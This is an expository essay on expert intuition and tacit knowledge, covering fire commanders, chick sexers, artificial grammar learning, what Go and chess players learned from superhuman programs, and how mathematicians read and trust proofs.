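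The hours in the table come from people who reached a high level, so they are probably too low for an average person, who might need longer or never get there. They are probably too high for someone who only wants to follow other people's arguments, since a reader doesn't have to find the ideas or win competitions. Researchers have counted the hours that masters and violinists put in, but not the hours it takes to become a competent reader of a field.

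## Experts who judge well but cannot say how

Experts often cannot explain their own judgements. The psychologist Gary Klein met this problem in 1985, when his team interviewed fire commanders, the officers who decide where to send crews and equipment at a fire. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews with 26 commanders who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each commander described a difficult incident from start to finish, and the interviewers then went back over every point where the commander could have acted differently.

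Across 32 incidents, commanders compared options at only 18 of 156 decision points, though Klein had expected them to choose between two options. At 127 points they recognised a familiar kind of situation and knew at once what to do, and at the other 11 they had to invent a plan. By their own estimate, they made 78% of the decisions in under a minute, and they mostly did not feel that they had decided anything.

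One fire officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the room became very hot and strangely quiet. The officer had no idea what was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. The officer attributed the decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and his team think that the heat, the quiet and the failure of the water did not fit the pattern of an ordinary house fire, and that the officer reacted to the mismatch.

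A fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local commanders had seen. They weighed options or invented plans in 12 of 22 decisions there, compared with 17 of 134 in the other incidents. Although they also had more time and other people to consult, the difference suggests that recognition depends on having seen that kind of fire before.

The interviews relied on memory, and the researchers did not formally check whether different people would classify the decisions in the same way. They also did not study whether the decisions were right. But they asked first about rules and comparisons, and looked for another description only when a commander could not report either, which should have made the main result less likely.

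### How recognition works

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his research on errors of judgement, to find out when intuition is reliable. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) adopts Herbert Simon's definition: "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". The expert notices a cue in the situation and recalls a pattern from long-term memory, along with an action that usually suits it. The expert then imagines carrying out the action, and adjusts it or chooses another if it would fail.

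Imagining an action takes effort and attention, so an expert can probably describe that part. Matching the situation to a familiar pattern is automatic, so it is probably harder to describe. Most people can see that a friend is tired without knowing which features of the face show it. Chess masters seem to use their chunks in much the same way when a good move comes to mind immediately.

An expert who can't name a cue may still be able to help someone else find it. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests showed it, but at first could not say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter took them through particular cases in detail and drew up a list of cues. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague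 then confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and created a course for new nurses.

### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching, before spending much on their feed. A chick sexer opens the bird's vent, examines a pinhead-sized bump for about half a second, and puts the chick in one of two trays. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they say in many cases they have no idea how they do it. *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, on The Last Word on Nothing, repeats a remark from that paper by a sexer who remembers a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

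Irving Biederman had looked at a published set of pictures of chicks on and off for almost twenty years without working out how males differ from females. He then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, to circle the important part of each picture. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) report that the difference was simple once they knew where to look. A bump there bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed with their sketches of the two shapes.

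To test the rule, they asked 36 students and staff at two universities, who knew nothing about chicks, to judge the sex of the chicks in 18 pictures. People at one university then spent about a minute reading a sheet with sketches that told them where to look. It compared the male bump to a ball or a watermelon and the pointed kind of female bump to an upside-down pine tree. Everyone then judged the pictures again. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, also judged them.

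| Group | Correct on the 18 pictures | Expected score if each type were as common as in real flocks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before reading the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after reading the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who had no sheet scored 59% the first time and 54% the second, so a second look does not explain the improvement. The sheet also raised the correlation across pictures between the novices' and professionals' scores from .21 to .82, which suggests that the two groups were now relying on much the same feature.

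The novices would not have beaten the professionals in a hatchery. The pictures came from a study of rare and difficult types, and the professionals could not press on the bump to see its shape better, as they do with a live chick. All five misjudged one female whose hollow bump looked like a bulge from the camera's angle. Holding the chick and opening the vent also take skill, and nobody tested the novices on either.

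Even so, the experiment is good evidence that this kind of knowledge can be put into words. None of the professionals remembered seeing such simple diagrams in training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked their work, and by their own estimates they took an average of 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy. Some of them described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they had some words for the difference, but they lacked a clear statement of where to look and what to look for, which an outsider supplied.

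The sheet covers only part of what sexers know. Sexers estimated that reaching their best performance took an average of 3.3 years, partly because they had to learn rare types that do not show the usual shapes. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone below about 97% accuracy lost money. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types would help sexers learn them faster. If so, sexers would be learning these types from pictures, and there may be no short rule for them.

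### Artificial grammars

In 1967 Arthur Reber reported an experiment in which people seemed to learn rules without knowing it. The rules formed an artificial grammar, a diagram of arrows that each carry a letter. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a string such as MVT or MTTV. People memorised some of these strings and then judged whether 44 new ones fitted the rules. They were right 79% of the time, well above chance, but could not state the rules. Reber called this implicit learning and argued that people had picked up the abstract rules unconsciously.

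A simpler explanation is that they remembered pairs of letters. Someone who has studied MVT and MTTV has seen the pairs MV, VT, MT, TT and TV. The new string MTTTVT contains only these pairs, so it looks right. In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) tested this with two kinds of wrong string. People were fairly good at rejecting strings with unfamiliar pairs, but much worse at rejecting strings with familiar pairs in the wrong places. They also recognised the pairs they had seen, so they were aware of much of what they had learned.

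Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgements of parts of strings could account for their judgements of whole strings. People revealed more when asked which letters could come next than when asked for a free description.

In an experiment by Gerry Altmann and colleagues, people who had seen strings of letters did about 5% better at judging sequences of tones that followed the same grammar. They must have learned something more abstract than pairs of letters, though perhaps not much more abstract.

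### The sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people who were learning to control a simulated system. In one version, the player runs a sugar factory and tries to keep its output at 9,000 tons by changing the number of workers. The player doesn't know the formula:

output now = 2 × workers − previous output

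In the formula, workers are in hundreds and output is in thousands of tons, and both run from 1 to 12. On about two thirds of turns, the program also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons. Without that random change, a player who hires 800 workers after an output of 5,000 tons gets 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. If the player keeps 800 workers, the next output is 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, or 5,000 tons. The formula is hard to guess because the same choice can produce quite different results.

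Practice improved people's control of such systems but not their answers to written questions about them, while verbal instruction improved only their answers. The best controllers tended to give the worst answers, which made it look as though people learned to control the factory and to describe it through separate mental systems.

Dianne Berry later helped to test a less dramatic explanation. In *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) point out that good players keep returning to the target and so see the same few situations repeatedly, while the questions cover the whole range, including many situations that only bad players meet. In their study, 38 students played two rounds of 30 turns and then answered 12 questions, averaging 5 correct answers, compared with about 3 expected from guessing. As predicted, good players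 met fewer different situations, and students who had met more situations answered more questions correctly, although the pattern held only under certain conditions. Good players may have known only what to do near the target, and so had nothing general to report.

### Whether the learning is unconscious

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed this research and concluded that nobody had satisfactorily shown unconscious learning. They argue that a fair test must ask about what people actually learned and be sensitive enough to detect everything they consciously know. A test that asks for rules when people have learned letter pairs fails the first requirement. A test that asks for a free description often fails the second, because people usually recognise more than they can recall.

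These demands are reasonable but hard to meet. A sensitive test may also pick up unconscious knowledge, since a person can choose the right letter on a hunch. Dienes and Berry (1997), who defend the idea of implicit learning, stress that people can control systems and classify strings without being able to describe fully how. Shanks and St. John accept this gap between performance and description. For anyone who wants to learn from an expert, the gap matters more than whether the expert learned consciously.

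Experts who do explain their judgements may give the wrong explanation. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements, and often offer a plausible reason instead. In an example from Kahneman and Klein, people who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates than people who start from $30,000, yet confidently deny that the first number influenced them.

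Ericsson and Simon replied to such doubts in 1980, arguing that people can report accurately what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud while they work, but are less reliable when someone later asks them for reasons. Steve Faloon's reports on his digit codes fit this view, because he gave them right after each list and Chase and Ericsson confirmed them with specially chosen lists. But thinking aloud can't reveal a cue that the expert never consciously noticed. The nurses described their cues only when interviewers worked through cases with them.

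### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein name two conditions for skilled intuition, neither of which requires experts to explain their judgments. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chick sexing meets both, since a chick is either male or female and sexers could settle a disagreement by cutting the bird open. Firefighters and nurses also work with fairly reliable cues.

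Predicting the price of a single share fails the first condition, because any useful public information should already be in the price. Long-term political forecasting fails it too. Philip Tetlock followed expert forecasters for fifteen years and found them no more accurate than untrained newspaper readers. Poker meets the condition despite the luck, because better play wins more often in the long run.

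Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century doctor often felt that particular patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by touching their tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease, which made his predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt certain that he could tell how candidates for officer training would perform, even after statistics showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and poor at another. For example, auditors may judge accounts receivable well but miss signs of fraud. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expert judgement develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

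### What a person can gain from a machine's advice

A hatchery manager can trust a chick sexer whose calls prove correct without knowing how to tell male chicks from females. A novice can sort chicks by following the rule on the instruction sheet. Neither understands why the male bump bulges, which would take some knowledge of how chicks develop. Someone who understood that might also be able to predict which chicks would be exceptions to the rule.

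Trust is probably the easiest of these to reach with a machine, provided people can compare its past answers with what actually happened. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared statistical or mechanical judgements with those of professionals. The mechanical judgements were clearly better in 63 studies and the professionals' in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. However, a good record on one task is little evidence of how well a machine will do on another. People also become more passive and less watchful when an algorithm makes the decisions, so they may not notice when it starts to fail. Where results take decades to appear, or nobody can check them, there is no record to justify trust, however confident the machine's answers sound.

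People can use a machine's rule only if someone extracts a version they can apply. Lewis Goldberg did something like this with human judges in 1970. He worked out a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who diagnosed patients from personality test scores. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, mainly because the formulas were consistent. But a formula that combines eleven scores is much harder to apply by eye than a rule about a round bump. If a machine's advantage comes from weighing hundreds of weak cues, there may be no short rule to extract, and people can then only copy its answer, as chess players do when they play a move that an engine recommends.

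Understanding why the advice is right depends much more on what the person already knows. According to Kahneman and Klein, Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find alone, but weaker players could see that the idea was sound once someone led them through it. They could do this because they already knew a great deal of chess. Kahneman and Klein make a similar point with a puzzle that asks for one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people find "sky" quickly, but almost everyone accepts it on hearing it, because they already know the words skydive, skylight and skyrocket. Someone who had never heard of a skylight would have to look it up or take that part of the answer on trust.

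## People facing machines stronger than themselves

An endgame table lists every chess position possible with a few given pieces, such as king and queen against king and rook. For each position, it gives the result of perfect play and the number of moves needed to reach it. Anyone can play these endings perfectly by consulting the table. Strong players have also tried to learn from such tables, and their attempts are some of the earliest evidence on what people can learn from a machine that plays better than they do.

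### Perfect play without reasons

A program builds a chess endgame table backwards. It first finds every checkmate position, then marks every position where a player can give checkmate in one move as a win. If all the defender's moves lead to positions marked as wins for the attacker, it marks the defender's position as lost. It repeats these steps until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. By 2005 such tables covered every position with up to six pieces, but they contain no plans or reasons.

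In chess, a queen normally beats a lone rook. In the early 1980s Ken Thompson built a computer table for this ending. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, top players at a tournament in New Jersey called the win easy, then failed repeatedly against the table's defence. In his newspaper column *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, Rubery repeats two stories from Frederic Friedel of ChessBase. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov failed in a hurried attempt and laughed in amazement at the defence. In 1993 the 14-year-old Peter Leko also failed, but he worked out the strategy in his head overnight and then played the ending flawlessly.

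Some defences are harder for people to face than a perfect one. On average, opponents made larger errors against a program that combined the table with information about how people usually play this ending than against a standard table.

Nobody could learn a large table by heart. The table for queen against two bishops has about 30 million entries after symmetrical duplicates are removed. At the eight seconds per pattern that chunking theory allows, memorizing them would take about 67,000 hours, which is more than a career of study at four hours a day. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought that people can understand only programs that fall within a "human window". *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes this window as the right balance between how much a program stores and how much it calculates. A large table falls outside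 it because it stores too much, and a program that works out every line of play from scratch falls outside it because it calculates far more than working memory allows.

### Two bishops against a knight

Endgame books had taught that a king and knight could hold out against a king and two bishops with a famous defensive set-up. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that the side with the bishops wins anyway. A. J. Roycroft, editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, then studied the ending for a long time with the table. He described five phases in one long winning line, and *EG* published detailed accounts of how to win.

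Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, call Roycroft the world's foremost endgame scholar. When researchers tested him, he could not master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". The table has about 121 million entries, so he must have learned something more general than individual moves. But he was only one person, and because he was unusually well prepared, most players would probably have learned less from the same study.

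Michie and Hayes-Michie then turned to queen against two bishops, which experts considered even less accessible. They sent thirteen grandmasters a winning line of 71 moves, with best play by both sides, and asked them to identify its phases or other major features. The table guaranteed that the moves were correct, so the request tested global comprehension, the ability to describe how the moves worked together. Only three grandmasters replied, and all three asked that their comments not be used publicly. The researchers thought the complexity of the problem had awed them, though some may have been too busy to reply.

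Part of the difficulty may be that a table doesn't mark which moves or positions belong together, as a teacher would by naming a pattern.

Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that a program could find the patterns in a table and then teach them to experts. They started with the much easier task of learning whether a position with two kings and a rook is legal. Their colleague Muggleton had written a program called CIGOL ("logic" backwards). The user gave it an illegal position with the white king on c4 and the black king next to it on d5, and then another with the kings on c5 and d6. CIGOL first proposed that a position is always illegal if the kings are on columns c and d and the rook is where it was in the examples. After the user rejected this, CIGOL invented a relation that holds between rows 4 and 5 and between rows 5 and 6. It labelled the relation p39 and prompted the user for a name, and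 the user typed "adjacent".

This worked because the user already had the concept and only had to recognise it. A relation that a program extracted from 30 million positions with a queen and two bishops might have no name in any language. A person would have to learn it from examples, and it might involve more variables than people can consider at once.

Human experts have done most of the work of putting machine results into terms people can understand. The English grandmaster John Nunn analysed more than twenty of Thompson's tables in three books published between 1992 and 1995. At the end of the last one, he was confident that explanations in "more human friendly terms" would continue to appear. Nunn's readers can study his explanations without repeating his years of work, but they learn only what he managed to put into words.

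The Glasgow researchers also had to consider whether the table itself was right. The only way they knew to check a table was to build a second one from scratch and compare the two. A match can justify trusting every answer without any understanding of chess strategy.

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

In the board game Go, two players place stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, who said that its play "made me question human creativity".

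In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They scored the moves with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. For each position, KataGo chose the best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. If these chances were 55% and 52%, the professional's move scored 97 out of 100.

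The average score changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move at which each game departed from every earlier game in the record. These departures had been coming later and later, as expected with a growing record, but after 2016 they began to come earlier.

The table shows how move quality changed, in points of winning chance, compared with ordinary moves before the programs arrived. The figures are adjusted for the player and the move number.

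| Type of move | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

A player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move raises the chance of winning by roughly 18 points against an opponent who had not improved. That is a large change for people already among the best in the world.

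The role of novelty is less clear than the paper's title suggests. New moves used to be noticeably worse than other moves and are now almost as good. But each game has only one first new move, and its extra gain is about half a point, out of about 36 points gained over the 60 moves by both players. Novelty measured this way directly accounts for very little of the improvement, though a new move may lead to positions that players handle better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

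### Copying or learning

The timing of professional Go players' improvement suggests that they did more than memorise the programs' moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. AlphaGo's games showed players only which moves it made. Free programs such as Leela Zero, released from October 2017, also showed the estimated chance of winning in any position and how the program would answer any alternative. Players improved after the free programs came out, but seeing only AlphaGo's moves seems to have brought no meaningful improvement.

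The improvement didn't start in 2016, which suggests that copying alone wasn't enough, but the free programs also gave players far more to copy, including an answer for any position they entered. The AI's reasoning, as the study calls it, consists of numbers and sequences of moves, with no explanation in words. So the result shows the value of being able to question a stronger player, but not whether the professionals understood the answers.

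In their larger study, Shin and colleagues ran five checks on whether memorisation could explain everything.

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every known sequence, so players could hardly have memorised the right move for the whole board. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
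- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's best play. Those had improved too.
- They looked only at new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. These also came earlier in the game than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, as if these had come first. If professionals had merely repeated the programs' discoveries, many of their new moves should have stopped counting as new. The results hardly changed.

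Together these checks make it very unlikely that professionals only repeated whole memorised sequences, but they are weaker at ruling out other forms of copying. A player may remember a program's second-best move, or a move from a different program, and the first check would count either as original. In the opening, stones in different corners hardly affect one another, so a player can reuse a memorised corner sequence on a board that nobody has seen before. The free programs also show how to answer an opponent's mistake, so players could have memorised many of those replies. The 600,000 moves amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, a small part of what professionals may have explored at home.

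Professionals most likely learned many new local patterns from the programs and got better at judging when to use them. Chess masters learn in much the same way from other masters' games. An experiment that asked professionals to explain their choices, or to predict how a program would evaluate unfamiliar positions, would test their understanding better than measuring the quality of their moves does.

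Good moves are not proof of a player's own skill if the player can consult a program. Shin, Kim and Kim showed that their measure could detect cheating in a real match between professionals, because a player who copies a program's choices has almost no gap between their moves and the program's. Reports of such cheating grew as more matches moved online during the pandemic. Some of the moves from 2020 and 2021 in the larger study might therefore have been copied from a program during play, but the improvement began well before then.

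### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Go professionals had to find the useful patterns in the programs' play themselves. For chess, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for extracting concepts directly from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game only by playing against itself. Some of these concepts seem to go beyond what people already know. The researchers showed four top grandmasters positions that clearly illustrated each concept, and all four got better at solving such positions.

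The grandmasters' improvement is encouraging because they were the people most likely to have met these ideas before, and they still had something to learn. But if each player were equally likely to do better or worse on a second attempt, all four would improve by luck one time in 16. Practice with this kind of puzzle could also explain some of the gain. Like people learning to sort chicks under an expert's eye, the grandmasters saw examples without an explanation in words, so they could learn to find the right move without being able to say what the concept was.

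Schut and colleagues conclude that this knowledge is "not beyond human grasp". That is true of the concepts they taught, but they had filtered those concepts for teachability. The experiment therefore can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would have been too hard for the grandmasters. It also can't show whether a good club player could learn the same concepts. Chunking theory suggests that this would be much harder for a player who knows far fewer patterns.

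### When a machine's explanation makes people worse

According to *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023), Michie divided learning systems into three classes. The first only performs better as it gets more data. A strong system must also express what it has learned in a form that people can understand. An ultra-strong system must also improve people's own performance. The last standard is the most useful test of whether a machine has taught people anything, because people may say they understand an explanation they can't use.

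*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) tested whether rules learned by a program help people learn simple two-player games. The program learned rules for playing well and expressed them as logical statements. Some people learned with these rules and others learned alone. Compared with people who learned alone, those given rules that satisfied two limits on complexity did significantly better, and those given rules that broke the limits did significantly worse.

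*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* conjectures that an explanation does harm when learning from it means searching through more possible rules than working memory can manage. For example, if a rule has three unfamiliar conditions and a learner can think of ten meanings for each, there are 1,000 possible rules to consider. The paper also conjectures that an explanation brings no benefit if applying it takes as much mental effort as a simpler method that needs less background knowledge. For example, a player who can find the winning move by looking one turn ahead gains nothing from a page of rules that leads to the same move.

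These limits resemble the findings on worked examples and the expertise reversal effect, although here a machine wrote the explanation. The order of teaching also matters. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, which sorts a long list by combining shorter sorted lists. This fits Cowan's view that people build large chunks gradually.

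Older programs expressed their rules in logic, and researchers often had to turn these into pictures or sentences by hand. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), language models can now justify their actions in English, which might speed up human learning. The paper also quotes Lanctot, a researcher who followed AlphaGo's influence on Go and hopes that superhuman programs will teach people new things.

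*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested this hope by having language models write explanations of an active learning strategy, a way of choosing what to examine next in order to learn the most. It compared how well people could make predictions afterwards, rather than asking them whether the explanations were clear. According to its subtitle, the explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching people the strategy. Models have improved a great deal since September 2025, so this may no longer be true.

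But better models will not automatically write better explanations for a particular reader. A fluent explanation can still contain too many new ideas at once, and a model that knows the subject better may include more of them. Unlike a textbook author, a model could question the reader, find out which chunks are missing and rewrite the explanation to suit. The reader can check whether that has worked by trying the problem again without help, as Leko did at breakfast.

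## How mathematicians read long proofs: checking steps and grasping the whole

Mathematicians struggled with each other's proofs long before computers wrote any. Proofs are useful for studying understanding because a reader can confirm every step and still not grasp the proof as a whole.

### What a test can ask

*An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics* (Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues, 2012) proposed seven kinds of question that test whether someone has understood a proof. The following short proof, similar to one used in this research, can illustrate all seven. It shows that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7 and 11 do.

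Suppose there were only finitely many primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Let M be 4 times their product, minus 1. Then M also leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and none of these primes divides it. Since M is odd, each of its prime factors leaves remainder 1 or 3. If they all left remainder 1, M would too, because (4a + 1)(4b + 1) = 4(4ab + a + b) + 1. So M has a prime factor that leaves remainder 3 and is not one of the primes we started with, which contradicts the assumption that we had included them all.

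| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms (local) | Is 15 one of the primes in the theorem? | No. It leaves remainder 3 but is not prime. |
| Logical status (local) | Why assume that the list is finite? | To derive a contradiction. |
| Justification (local) | Why can't a prime on the list divide M? | It divides M + 1, so it can't also divide M. |
| Main idea (global) | What is the proof in one sentence? | Any finite list lets us build a number with a missing prime as a factor. |
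| Structure (global) | What is the formula with a and b for? | It shows that some factor of M leaves remainder 3. |
| Transfer (global) | Does the method work for primes that leave remainder 5 when divided by 6? | Yes, with 6 in place of 4. |
| Examples (global) | What happens if the list is 3, 7 and 11? | M = 923 = 13 × 71, and 71 is a new prime of the right kind. |

Third-year students at Edinburgh averaged about 75% on multiple-choice questions of these kinds, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Proof comprehension questions* (2021).

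Putting the plan of a proof first is a natural way to help readers with the global questions. In 1983 Uri Leron suggested writing proofs in levels, with the main ideas at the top and the details further down. In *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (2014), Fuller, Weber and colleagues tested this on 300 mathematics students at leading American universities. They used two proofs, one using calculus and the other about the primes discussed above. Each student read one of them, either in levels or in the usual order.

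Of those who read the calculus proof in levels, 76% picked the right summary, compared with 63% of those who read it in the usual order. But for the proof about primes, 63% of those who read it in levels could apply the ideas to an example, compared with 91% of the others. The other differences were not statistically significant. The difference for the calculus proof was only just significant, and with nine comparisons it could easily be chance.

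In interviews, 14 of 18 students complained that proofs written in levels jumped around, which Fuller and colleagues think strained their working memory. One student followed the calculus proof easily after a semester of similar arguments, but couldn't absorb the one about primes. Fuller and colleagues suggest that a summary helps mainly when the reader already knows the methods it names. Chunking theory would predict this, since a reader who has often used Rolle's theorem can treat "use Rolle's theorem" as one unit, while other readers would need the instruction explained.

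### Where readers look

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eyes of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students while they judged whether six short arguments were valid. One argument applied the method above to primes that leave remainder 1. It relied on the false claim that a number leaving remainder 1 must have a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. For example, 9 leaves remainder 1, but its only prime factor, 3, does not. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it.

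Students and mathematicians took about the same total time to read the proofs, but students spent 55% of it looking at formulas and mathematicians 45%. Students' eyes also rested longer on each spot in a formula, which suggests that they found the symbols harder to take in. Mathematicians moved between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. They did this most where the second line needed a reason that the author had left out. So even on short proofs, much of an expert's effort seems to go into supplying missing reasons, which requires knowing what they might be.

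Many mathematicians say that they first read through a proof quickly to get the big picture and then go back for the details. In one survey, 92% agreed that they often did this with proofs in respected journals. But the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study took, on average, about half of their reading time to reach the last line. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos, who had gathered much of the evidence for skimming, objected that averages hid the differences among readers and that in many individual readings the mathematician had reached the last line early. Inglis and Alcock replied in *Skimming* that one of these early arrivals was a single glance after 0.6% of the reading time, probably caused by a blink or a head movement. That reader did not look at the last line again until about halfway through.

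Both sides accepted that the proofs might have been too short to need skimming. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, therefore asked ten mathematicians to bring a research paper they already planned to read. The papers ran from 4 to 53 pages, and the readings lasted 17 to 65 minutes. None reached the last third of the paper within the first third of their reading time. One did not understand the introduction and never got far beyond the first few pages.

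This is good evidence against a quick first pass through the whole paper, although the screen showed one page at a time, which made jumping ahead awkward. Inglis and Alcock also suggest that mathematicians may mean the entire session when they talk about skimming. That seems plausible, since nobody could check 53 pages of research line by line in an hour. Or experts may be wrong about how they read, much as chick sexers have trouble describing what they look for.

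Eye movements may also be too coarse to show whether a reader is checking a proof or trying to understand it. In *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018) asked people to read some proofs to check them and others to understand them, and found almost no difference in where the readers looked.

### Disagreement and trust

The mathematicians in the 2012 study agreed about the three arguments with clear mistakes and split 7–5, 5–7 and 6–6 on the other three. One of the disputed arguments went straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3". The step is valid because 3 is prime, and any mathematician can supply that reason, but it is nearly the whole proof. Readers who can fill a gap instantly may still disagree about whether a proof is acceptable without the missing step.

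Larger studies found similar splits. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians about one calculus argument. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians also judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or a student had written them.

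Mathematicians seem to agree more about which proofs explain a result than about which proofs are valid. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same statement and found extremely high agreement. This does not show that explanation is a clearer idea than validity, because comparing two proofs may be easier than judging one on its own.

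Explanation is also closer to what mathematicians want from a proof. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine successful researchers, all of whom said they read proofs for ideas to use in their own work. One of them always assumes that a proof in a journal is correct. Another looks for the big idea and often skips the details, even when refereeing, reasoning that if the idea works, the details probably will too.

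It makes some sense for a reader to be more confident in a theorem than in every step of its long proof. Suppose a reader is 99% sure of each of 100 steps, and that errors in different steps are independent. The chance that all the steps are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, yet the reader may still be over 90% sure that the theorem is true. Weber and Mejia-Ramos suggest that readers bundle steps into a few methods and ask whether those methods could prove the theorem. If they could, someone can probably repair a faulty step.

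Mathematicians also rely on each other. In *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, Dreher and Heinze (2018) asked 243 mathematicians, most of them professors, when they accept a theorem in their daily work. They agreed most with having checked the proof step by step themselves, but only a minority rejected every other reason, such as having checked the main ideas or knowing that many others had checked the proof. Full professors trusted journals less than postdocs did, and people who had never refereed a paper trusted them more than experienced referees did. These are self-reports, so mathematicians may rely on others more than they say.

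### Lemmas as chunks

A lemma is a small result that an author proves on the way to a larger one. In the proof about primes, "a product of numbers that leave remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1" is a lemma. Someone who knows it well recalls it as one unit, without multiplying out the brackets. Definitions work the same way: "prime" replaces "a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide". A theory is a large collection of related definitions and lemmas, and learning a theory gives a mathematician schemas as well as chunks.

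Suppose a proof has 10,000 lines. Its author groups every ten lines into a lemma, every ten lemmas into a larger result, and so on until ten main results imply the theorem. A reader who trusts those ten results can see from them why the theorem follows. A reader who doubts one of them can follow a single branch to the bottom by reading 40 lines, ten at each of the four levels. But checking the whole proof means reading all 10,000 lines and the 1,110 statements above them. Lemmas reduce how much a reader has to hold in mind, but they reduce the work of checking only when the proof uses the same lemma more than once.

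A lemma also differs from an ordinary chunk such as FBI because a person can use it correctly without ever having known how its parts fit together. This lets mathematicians build on work they have not read. However, a lemma's statement doesn't include the method used to prove it, which may be the more valuable part. One mathematician whom Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed reads proofs carefully because "you steal good ideas out of good proofs".

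### Proofs too long for one reader

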